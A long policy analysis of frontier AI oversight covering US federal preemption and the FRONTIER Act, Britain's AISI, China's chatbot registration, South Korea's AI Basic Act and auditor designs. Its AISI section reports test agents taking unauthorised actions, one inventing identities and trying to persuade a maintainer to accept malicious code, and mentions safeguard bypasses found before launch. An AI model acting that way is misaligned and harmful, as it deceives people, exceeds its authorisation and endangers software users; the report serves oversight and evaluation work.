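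Those figures cover AI law in general, and very few of the 131 laws deal with frontier models. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois are very similar and mostly exempt small companies. A better argument for a federal ceiling on state frontier laws is that a catastrophe would cross state borders, and that only the federal government can combine a company's safety reports with classified intelligence about who is trying to steal its models. A ceiling would also spare developers several overlapping audits at a time when auditors are scarce. But this argument holds only if there is a federal regulator good enough to replace the states, and the July text doesn't provide one.

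Supporters of a federal floor want national coverage without that risk. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), told the same panel that Congress should find the strongest protections the states have written and match them. He argued that the federal law would then become the common standard, and courts could settle any direct conflicts. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected to the June draft in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, describing it as replacing "a state floor with a federal ceiling".

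A floor also lets a state respond when the federal rules become outdated. The FRONTIER Act includes an audit partly because Illinois wrote one first. A permanent ceiling in 2026 would have prevented states from trying the next idea, such as California's proposal for independent testing throughout a model's training. However, under a floor, companies may face real differences between state rules, and Schruers could reasonably say that this leaves the industry with the patchwork it has now.

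Trahan has moved in this direction. On 19 November she released a new section-by-section summary that changes Section 9 to "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the bill. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

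Some state legislators would rather have no preemption clause. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that on 16 June, 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to strip preemption from the June draft. Their letter warned that the industry would "weaponize such a provision in court". That worry also applies to a floor, because if a clause saves only stricter laws, companies can sue over whether a state's law is strict enough. Without a clause, a company would need to show an actual conflict between state and federal law. States could also keep weaker or duplicate rules, which would add paperwork for developers but rarely make anyone less safe.

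Leaving the preemption clause out may be politically impossible. According to LawAI, Obernolte had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill that displaced state AI laws. If Republicans would vote for a national regulator only in exchange for preemption, removing the clause could leave the country with no federal regulator and only a few state laws. How much preemption is worth accepting depends on how good the regulator would be, so the missing budget matters here too.

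### Pressure on states without a statute

The Trump administration has moved against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the Attorney General to set up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also denies part of a federal broadband fund to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement that treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with federal regulation. Colorado's act doesn't target frontier models.

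Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports Butler's objection that neither a president nor the FTC can cancel a state law. He is right that an executive order doesn't displace state law by itself, which is why the order relies on lawsuits and funding. No court has yet decided how much the task force can achieve. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled.

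A White House letter was enough to stop a frontier AI bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google salesman, proposed a law much like California's, with public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days, and a right for whistleblowers to sue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February the White House wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

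The letter had no legal force, and other factors may have contributed to the bill's failure. Still, the episode suggests that the administration can discourage new state laws where its own party governs, even if it never wins in court. It has less influence in California or New York. The fight did not hurt Fiefia, who beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

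### Who decides whether a state law is "more protective"

Under Trahan's change, someone would have to compare each state law with the federal one, and the result won't always be obvious. Her summary, as Broadband Breakfast describes it, doesn't specify who would make that comparison.

The Illinois audit is stricter in scope, because the auditor reports on compliance with the whole section on frameworks and transparency, while the federal auditor would check only whether the developer follows its framework. But the federal auditor would be entitled to access staff and systems, and the Illinois law has no provision on such access. A court that compared the laws as a whole could therefore find either one stricter. If it compared them one duty at a time, Illinois could keep its broader scope while the federal rule on access also applied.

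Unless the new text provides otherwise, judges would decide, most likely after a developer sued a state or contested a penalty. Judges are independent of both governments, but a case could take years, and courts in different parts of the country might disagree. The Under Secretary could decide faster, by regulation, and with more technical knowledge. But a federal official could then abolish a state's audit by declaring it no more protective than the federal one, and states would have good reason to distrust that arrangement under an administration that called Utah's bill unfixable.

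Congress has dealt with a similar problem in health privacy. Federal law there overrides contrary state rules unless they are "more stringent", a phrase that a federal regulation defines in some detail. A frontier AI law could define its standard in the statute itself, by requiring a duty-by-duty comparison and treating shorter deadlines, wider audits and lower thresholds as more protective. It could also name the existing state laws that survive, which would at least settle the question for California, New York and Illinois.

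### A separate department, and prospects for the bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar introduced a very different bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause advanced AI development, and outlaw superintelligent systems and any others with listed "precursor" traits, the magazine Reason reported in November. The bill has not become law either.

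A separate department could have its own budget and a head who answers to Congress for AI alone, which would avoid some of the conflicts that the Commerce Secretary faces. It would also need much stronger inspection powers than the FRONTIER Act offers. To enforce a ban, a regulator has to know what companies are training before they announce it, and a company breaking the ban would have a strong reason not to report it. Creating a new department would take time, though Congress could also create one under a less drastic law than this one.

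Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. By 1 December, Trahan was instead rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. H.R. 9925 will expire when the present Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

Democrats will then control both chambers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory frontier safety rules but warns that divided government makes the timing and scope of any law uncertain. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor that protects stricter state laws. If President Trump vetoed such a bill, Democrats would need about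 30 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. At the December panel, Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and Butler did not expect the President to sign one in that time.

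## Oversight bodies in Britain, China, South Korea and other countries

Britain has an expert institute that tests frontier models when developers agree. In China, the internet regulator registers chatbots before the public can use them. South Korea has a general AI law with duties for developers of the largest models, but the government is not yet issuing fines under it.

| | Britain | China | South Korea |
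|---|---|---|---|
| Main body | AI Security Institute (AISI) | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Legal basis | No statute | Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 |
| What brings a developer in | Its own agreement | Offering a generative AI service to the public in China | For the frontier duties, more than 10^26 operations of training compute and other criteria |
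| Power over a foreign developer | None | Having its service blocked | Demanding documents, ordering corrections, small fines |
| Main thing examined | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The content of answers | The developer's own risk management |

### What Britain gets by agreement

The British government set up AISI in 2023. Its annual budget is roughly $80 million, about eight times CAISI's, according to figures in the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues observe in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that the institute has no statutory mandate and tests only the models that companies choose to submit.

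AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in July that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had given AISI recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

AISI's best-documented recent work is a set of cybersecurity tests from late July 2026. In ten of 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade one maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm.

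AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would see such behaviour. They do show that a government tester can cause an incident, so any authority that gains access to these models will need good containment.

AISI has no power to stop a release, even when it finds a problem. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* includes a House of Lords debate from June in which a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The peer said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic launched the models anyway. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models before launch. Anthropic may have had good reasons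 for its decision.

AISI's access to models has also been unreliable. In 2024 a Commons committee was worried by reports that the institute could not get some developers' models, as Computer Weekly reported. In July 2026 the chair of another Commons committee said that the United States had delayed British access to particular advanced models in the preceding weeks, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

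Britain's access to models got worse in September, when Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until American authorities judged them secure. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed its decision in October after Narayan lobbied against it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AISI then resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan said he was confident of testing the latest models, but that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

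AISI therefore depends on the consent of both the developer and the developer's home government. A British statute could replace the developer's consent with a legal duty, but it could not stop the White House from telling an American company to refuse. Britain has a somewhat stronger position with Google DeepMind, which is based in London, although its parent company is Californian.

### Proposals for a British frontier AI law

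Successive British governments have considered a frontier AI law without introducing one. In January 2025, ministers said they would soon consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (Society for Computers & Law, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). Six months later, an MP asked whether the AI Security Institute (AISI) would get statutory powers. The minister replied that the government should regulate most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

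In October, after the incidents of summer 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and proposed changes to a cybersecurity bill already before the House of Lords, which could cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, pointed out in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Even the reporting duty might apply only to operators of essential services that suffer an attack.

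Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that humans must always keep control of AI systems. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek international agreement on four "guardrails", including checks by independent experts on how developers manage risk. For now he is asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation.

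*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the parliamentary Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identifies ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of any power to halt deployment. It calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit a release and suspend a service.

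The proposed powers would cover models still in development, the stage at which a host authority usually has the least leverage. The committee accepts that companies based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, build most of the leading models.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single regulator covering the whole AI supply chain. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel MP, has also introduced a private member's bill to ban artificial superintelligence and restrict its precursors. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that such bills rarely become law and that this one lacks government backing.

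People who want a regulator disagree about whether it should be AISI. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Sobel's bill, has proposed giving AISI the authority to set and enforce safety standards. The people who best understand the models would then make the decisions, and Britain wouldn't need to recruit a second team from a very small pool of experts.

Under the Commons business committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, also wanted AISI to remain a scientific body, at arm's length from ministers. They credited its cooperative approach with much of its success. Engineers are likely to speak more freely to a research institute than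 to an agency that could fine their employer, and scientists who don't have to defend penalties in court can spend more time improving their tests.

Compulsory access would weaken this argument, because AISI would no longer depend on developers' goodwill to get access to each model. It would still need goodwill to learn what worries a developer's engineers, which a legal demand for weights or documents may not reveal. Separate bodies seem the better choice, provided that the regulator can order developers to give AISI access and employs enough specialists to question AISI's findings. Without those specialists, the official with the power to halt a release would be relying on AISI's summary.

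The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that Britain may eventually need a new frontier regulator, but notes a debate over whether to wait because the science and standards are immature. Waiting would let Britain avoid writing poor tests into law, but it would also leave AISI dependent on voluntary access while the models grow more capable.

Caputo and colleagues suggest that the law apply to foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on Britain. The British authorities would rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where they could, and keep the power to act directly in an emergency. This would suit a country with a modest market, but the United States currently has no regulator that could give such an assurance about OpenAI or Anthropic.

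### China's registration system

The CAC, China's internet regulator, decides which chatbots the Chinese public can use. In 2023 it and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. These require a company to complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithm before launching a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which covers practically any general chatbot. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 generative AI services.

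China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes the detailed requirements. Its 2024 technical document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 builds on this document.

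The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. A second bank has at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those sampled. A third bank is used to check whether the model refuses too much, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these legitimate questions. The company may run the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Local offices of the CAC examine the application and test the model with their own questions.

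Unlike the British, American and Korean systems, this one sets a pass mark that a developer must reach before launch. After launch, CAC officials can inspect a provider, which must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. The authorities can also suspend the service, or have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so the CAC has had little reason to examine them.

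Even so, registration is not an audit for catastrophic risk. The list of 31 risks does not include a model evading its developer's control. The tests examine answers to questions, which reveal little about what an autonomous agent would do with internet access and a long task. Nobody has to check how well the company protects its model weights. The Interim Measures also exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese developer can run a more powerful model internally without registering it.

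China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for risks including cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory concluded that none of the models had crossed its red lines.

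*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends evaluating dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance and the option of a shutdown. Zeng Yi leads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. The recommendation does not bind any of them, but China could make it a rule fairly easily by adding such tests to an assessment that companies already have to pass.

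### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, with the Ministry of Science and ICT in charge. In a survey by Schwab and colleagues, only South Korea and the EU have binding risk assessment duties that cover the whole economy and apply to AI providers.

The duties that matter most for frontier developers are in Article 32. They apply to AI systems that were trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American state laws, and that meet further criteria on how advanced and risky they are. The developer itself must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. Schwab and colleagues note that the law mentions general risks and harm to infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability,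 but no specifically catastrophic risk such as help with biological weapons.

Their paper is inconsistent on whether the Act also requires developers to have their models tested. One passage describes Article 30 as a binding evaluation duty on developers, but the abstract says no jurisdiction outside the EU has one. The abstract is closer to the text of the Act. Article 30 supports voluntary certification and directs companies to "endeavour" to obtain it before they offer high-impact AI, meaning AI for sensitive uses such as health care or hiring.

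A foreign company without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any of three size tests: worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year, 10 billion won from AI services, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The representative submits the company's Article 32 results to the ministry, and the law treats the representative's breaches as the company's own. OpenAI would meet the first test easily. A smaller foreign laboratory that published a powerful model's weights for free might not meet any of them.

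If the ministry suspects a breach, it can demand documents, send officials into business premises and order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $20,000), and apply to companies that ignore such an order, fail to appoint a representative or fail to tell users that they are dealing with AI. A company that neglects its Article 32 duties can be fined for it only if it then disobeys an order. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any fines, so the first would come in 2027 at the earliest.

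South Korea opened its own AI safety institute in November 2024, inside a public electronics research institute, and the Act gives it a statutory basis. Like AISI, it has no enforcement powers. The data protection regulator has so far had the most visible effect of any Korean authority on a foreign developer. In February 2025 DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in Korea on the regulator's recommendation. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and downloads resumed about two months later. Officials obtained a quick change from a Chinese company under an ordinary privacy law, but the case did not concern how the model could be misused to cause harm.

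### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

Schwab and colleagues looked for this pattern in 19 countries and other territories plus the EU, which they call "AI middle-powers" because none hosts a company that has trained a model above California's compute threshold. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in the original texts up to 30 July 2026. They recorded each provision on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded where a thorough search found nothing on a subject.

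A review of 20 jurisdictions found 101 relevant documents. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments don't define general-purpose AI, so it is often unclear whether they cover the company that trained a model or only the businesses that use it.

Of 136 provisions on evaluation, 90 allow or require companies and agencies to assess themselves, and 30 allow for assessment by an independent third party. Only six are in binding law. Most name a type of test without saying what result would count as a failure. Only two provisions, in the EU's Code of Practice and in AISI's description of its methods, call for "uplift" tests, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do. Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require anyone to share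 the results with a named authority.

Four of the countries have chosen distinct designs:

- Japan works through purchasing. Its 2026 guideline on government use of generative AI requires suppliers to pass checks before release and again after a major update, but binds only companies that sell to the government. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so its practical effect may be greater than its legal force.
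- Singapore publishes test methods that anyone can use. Its AI Verify toolkit names specific technical attacks, which few government toolkits do. The government has undertaken to test frontier models itself, but developers have no duty to use the methods.
- India has issued national guidelines that call for human approval of critical autonomous actions. A committee has also proposed independent audits of AI in financial services, which would give the work to a sector that already has experienced supervisors.
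- Canada is expanding its safety institute, now called the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute. It also has a voluntary code, which a Canadian expert said carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it.

A long guideline can add more provisions to these counts than a short, strict law. The researchers selected the 20 jurisdictions deliberately, so the percentages may not apply to the rest of the world. Their categories also draw on the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU score well. These limits matter less for the finding that few binding duties apply to developers, because a survey organised differently would have to find more binding laws to contradict it.

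### Expertise without powers, and powers without expertise

Schwab and colleagues found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI. Of these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. The others, including the institutes in Britain, Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, can publish a worrying result or tell the developer privately, but they cannot require the developer to respond.

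Regulators that have powers over AI developers usually acquired them for another purpose. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, can order a compulsory audit and impose fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. It is in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic as a supervisor and has been monitoring the summer's hacking incidents, according to ITPro's *Reports*. If an escaped agent copied customer records, the office could investigate the leak. It would find it much harder to judge whether the developer should have expected the escape, a question largely outside its remit.

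A regulator without technical expertise can still be useful, because it can make a company produce documents and can hire outside specialists to read them. But it may accept a poor technical answer or order a change that does nothing for safety. Expert institutes have a better record of finding specific flaws before release, but a foreign government can end their access with one instruction, as happened to AISI in September.

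Britain's lack of powers should be quicker to fix than South Korea's lack of expertise. A single Act of Parliament could give a British regulator the right to demand models, whereas AISI has needed three years and a large budget to learn how to test them. South Korea would have to recruit or train people whom frontier developers also want to hire. The obstacle in Britain is a lack of political will, and ministers have been promising proposals since January 2025.

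As far as the public record shows, Britain's AISI has tested more unreleased frontier models by asking developers for access than the EU's AI Office has by using its legal right to it.

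## Government inspectors, licensed private auditors and embedded evaluators

A government that wants to audit a frontier developer can send its own officials or have outsiders do the work. Two American proposals would have government-licensed private organisations do the audits. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that each company negotiates with them.

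*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by a licensed private body in exchange for protection from some lawsuits. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The table compares both schemes with a government inspector and with the team that the nonprofit evaluator METR has placed at Anthropic.

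| | Government inspector | Licensed body in Ball's proposal | IVO under the FRONTIER Act | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | The government | The developer | The developer | Anthropic |
| Who pays | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer; the bill doesn't say | Donors; AI companies provide free access to models |
| What it may see | Whatever the law lets it demand | Whatever it makes a condition of certification | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, with some exclusions |
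| Who gets its findings | The regulator | The developer, and the licensing commission if it investigates | The regulator and the developer at the same time; the public gets a redacted copy | Anthropic, and the public after redactions |
| Who can overrule it | A minister or a court | The commission, by revoking its licence | The regulator, by ordering a new assessment or revoking its licence | Nobody can veto its findings, but Anthropic can redact them |

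### Government inspectors

A government inspector, such as the bank-style supervisor that Wills proposes, doesn't need the developer's goodwill. The developer could not replace this supervisor after a bad report, as it could a private auditor. But working for the government doesn't guarantee independence, since developers can offer supervisors much better-paid jobs.

Governments also have trouble hiring enough people who can do this work, so they need to decide which parts of an audit to keep for themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reviews nine existing auditing regimes for guidance, most of them American, including those for aircraft, radio devices, medical software and company accounts.

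Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the checks are expensive and the evidence is sensitive. They also do more in industries that a few companies dominate. At American nuclear plants, for example, public officials judge the evidence on cybersecurity and collect much of it themselves. Private firms do most of the testing of radio devices, because there are far too many kinds for officials to test each one and a faulty device does less harm.

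Stein and colleagues turn these patterns into a test with three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the tests are standardised.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and none requires sensitive information.
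3. Pick the kind of auditor that suits both answers.

For AI, the choice between public and private auditors depends largely on how deeply they examine the model. A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. A white-box test also examines the model's internal workings, and a gray-box test gives the tester partial access to them. Stein and colleagues want public bodies to take part directly in gray-box and white-box tests for critical dangers, such as help with weapons. They would leave simple benchmark tests, audits of a company's governance and most audits of its security to a private market under public oversight.

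Stein and colleagues' advice on security is the least convincing part. A thorough security audit of a frontier developer would reveal how to steal its models, and intelligence agencies know the most about who might try. Stein and colleagues make an exception for security audits involving information that would harm the public if it leaked, but at a frontier developer that could cover most of the important ones.

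They also describe a useful compromise, in which the government appoints an outside specialist. An auditor who wants more work then has to satisfy the government instead of the developer. But public tendering is slow, and the specialist may need a security clearance.

Even with outside help, public auditing needs a large staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU may need hundreds of auditing staff, with up to a dozen people examining a single threat. The EU's AI Office has far fewer. The estimate is rough because it scales staffing levels in other industries to the size of the American generative AI market in 2024, and the amount of audit work may not be proportional to revenue.

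A more serious limitation is that the study describes how governments divide the work but does not measure whether the audits caught problems. Aviation is one of its examples of heavy public involvement, yet this involvement did not prevent the failures in certifying Boeing's 737 MAX.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. Under his plan, a legislature would create a commission of government experts and outside appointees, which would license several private bodies. Each body would write its own safety and security standards. A developer would choose one body, which would audit it once a year. While the developer remained certified, people harmed by someone else's misuse of its models could not sue the developer for damages.

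A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also remain liable for accidents with its internal models, such as one that escaped from a test and defrauded strangers. Legislators could narrow the protection further, for instance by limiting it to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Or they could have courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

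Ball compares AI with the telephone network. A fraudster's victims can't sue the phone company, because telephones have so many uses that the company could not take responsibility for all of them. He worries that without similar protection, judges and juries with no expertise would set the first real safety standards for AI through individual lawsuits.

But a developer can do much more about misuse than a phone company can. Ball's own list of frontier safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick, and he says only the developer can take primary responsibility for them. Certification is supposed to ensure that the developer takes that responsibility. But if the certifying body is lax, victims lose their claim against the developer and get nothing in return.

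The plan does better on expertise. Private bodies could try different methods, including automated audits by AI agents, and could specialise in open-weight models or other niches. The commission would mainly check that applicants were technically capable and independent of the industry, and would have no broad power to write rules. To keep the bodies independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off their boards, and capping the proportion of staff from the industry.

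Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that didn't fear lawsuits could simply stay out.

### How the FRONTIER Act would license auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives bill would make outside assessment compulsory for "very large" frontier developers, the bill's top size tier. The scheme would work as follows:

1. An organisation applies to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security for a licence. Its plan must explain how it would measure a developer's safety, how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer made them, and how it would keep its methods up to date. It must also name its subcontractors and its staff's qualifications.
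2. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.
3. The developer hires a licensed IVO and gives it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The IVO's report must describe any important limit on what it could see.
4. The IVO reports at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
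5. The developer has 14 days to tell the IVO what it will do about the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
6. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a response that includes this opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If the IVO later learns something that invalidates a favourable finding, it must file a supplementary report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order.

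Sending the report to both sides at once prevents the developer from seeing the final version first and pressing for changes. The Under Secretary and the US Attorney General can also demand the unredacted report and the evidence behind it. By contrast, Illinois will receive its auditors' reports only after the developer has redacted them.

Under the bill, an IVO must judge whether a developer has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that its safeguards ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This judgement is very difficult, and two honest IVOs could disagree completely after examining the same evidence. A safety engineer can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but deciding how much economic growth or medical research would justify that risk is a political question that a private firm has no special authority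 to answer.

The IVO also can't make the developer act on its advice. The bill penalises a very large developer that refuses access or fails to respond. But the developer must describe the corrections it "has taken or intends to take", and no penalty clearly applies if it intends to take none. Unless the danger is imminent, the main pressure would come from the IVO's published criticism.

The requirement might also take a long time to begin. Existing very large developers would have a year to hire an IVO, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity for a client. The year would never start if no organisation qualified, and if only one did, every very large developer would have to compete for its time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs, so legislators would learn of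 any shortage.

### Shopping for a lenient auditor

Under either scheme, the developer chooses its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues note that this has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. A ban on paying for a favourable result doesn't solve these problems, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract, or its access, after a harsh report.

Ball would discourage lax auditing by making all of a lax auditor's clients suffer for it. Suppose companies A and B both choose the most lenient private auditor, and B's poorly supervised model then causes a major harm. The commission could revoke the auditor's licence, and both companies would lose their legal protection. Each company would therefore have a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients.

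The threat of revoking a lenient auditor's licence would work best when the auditor is small. If it had certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and officials might hesitate. Companies would also need to recognise a lenient auditor before an accident, when its low prices and quick approvals might look like efficiency.

The FRONTIER Act threatens the auditor more directly. The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence after finding any of the following:

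- the IVO's plan was materially misleading, or the IVO departed from it in a way that seriously impaired its work;
- the IVO is no longer independent of the industry;
- technology has made its methods obsolete;
- it has broken its duties under the Act;
- a model it verified did not meet the safety standard.

An IVO can escape the last of these if it identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. So a lax IVO could lose its licence even if no one is hurt. An IVO might also protect itself by listing every conceivable flaw in its reports, which would make it hard for the regulator to tell which were serious.

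The licence matters even more because the bill would protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. IVOs might be unable to get insurance without some protection, but this much would leave the regulator as almost the only body able to punish a careless IVO.

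The most promising remedy in the bill is the Under Secretary's power to order an extra assessment at any time, including to reproduce earlier findings. The order can go to "a licensed IVO", which seems to include one the developer didn't choose. If the Under Secretary ordered repeats of a few randomly chosen assessments each year, an IVO could never be sure that a lenient report would go unnoticed.

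A regulator could also appoint the auditors itself and pay them from a levy on developers. Brundage and colleagues don't propose this, but they call for urgent research into alternatives to developers paying auditors directly, and want progress by the end of 2026. They also point to a problem with borrowing rules from accounting, where a client that provides more than about 10% or 15% of a firm's fees can threaten its independence. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below that limit. A large accounting or consulting firm could do so easily, but it would probably know less about frontier models.

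### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting outside evaluators who would work much as employees do. Its first announced partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

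Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic deserves credit for its candour, but Accenture will still be evaluating a client.

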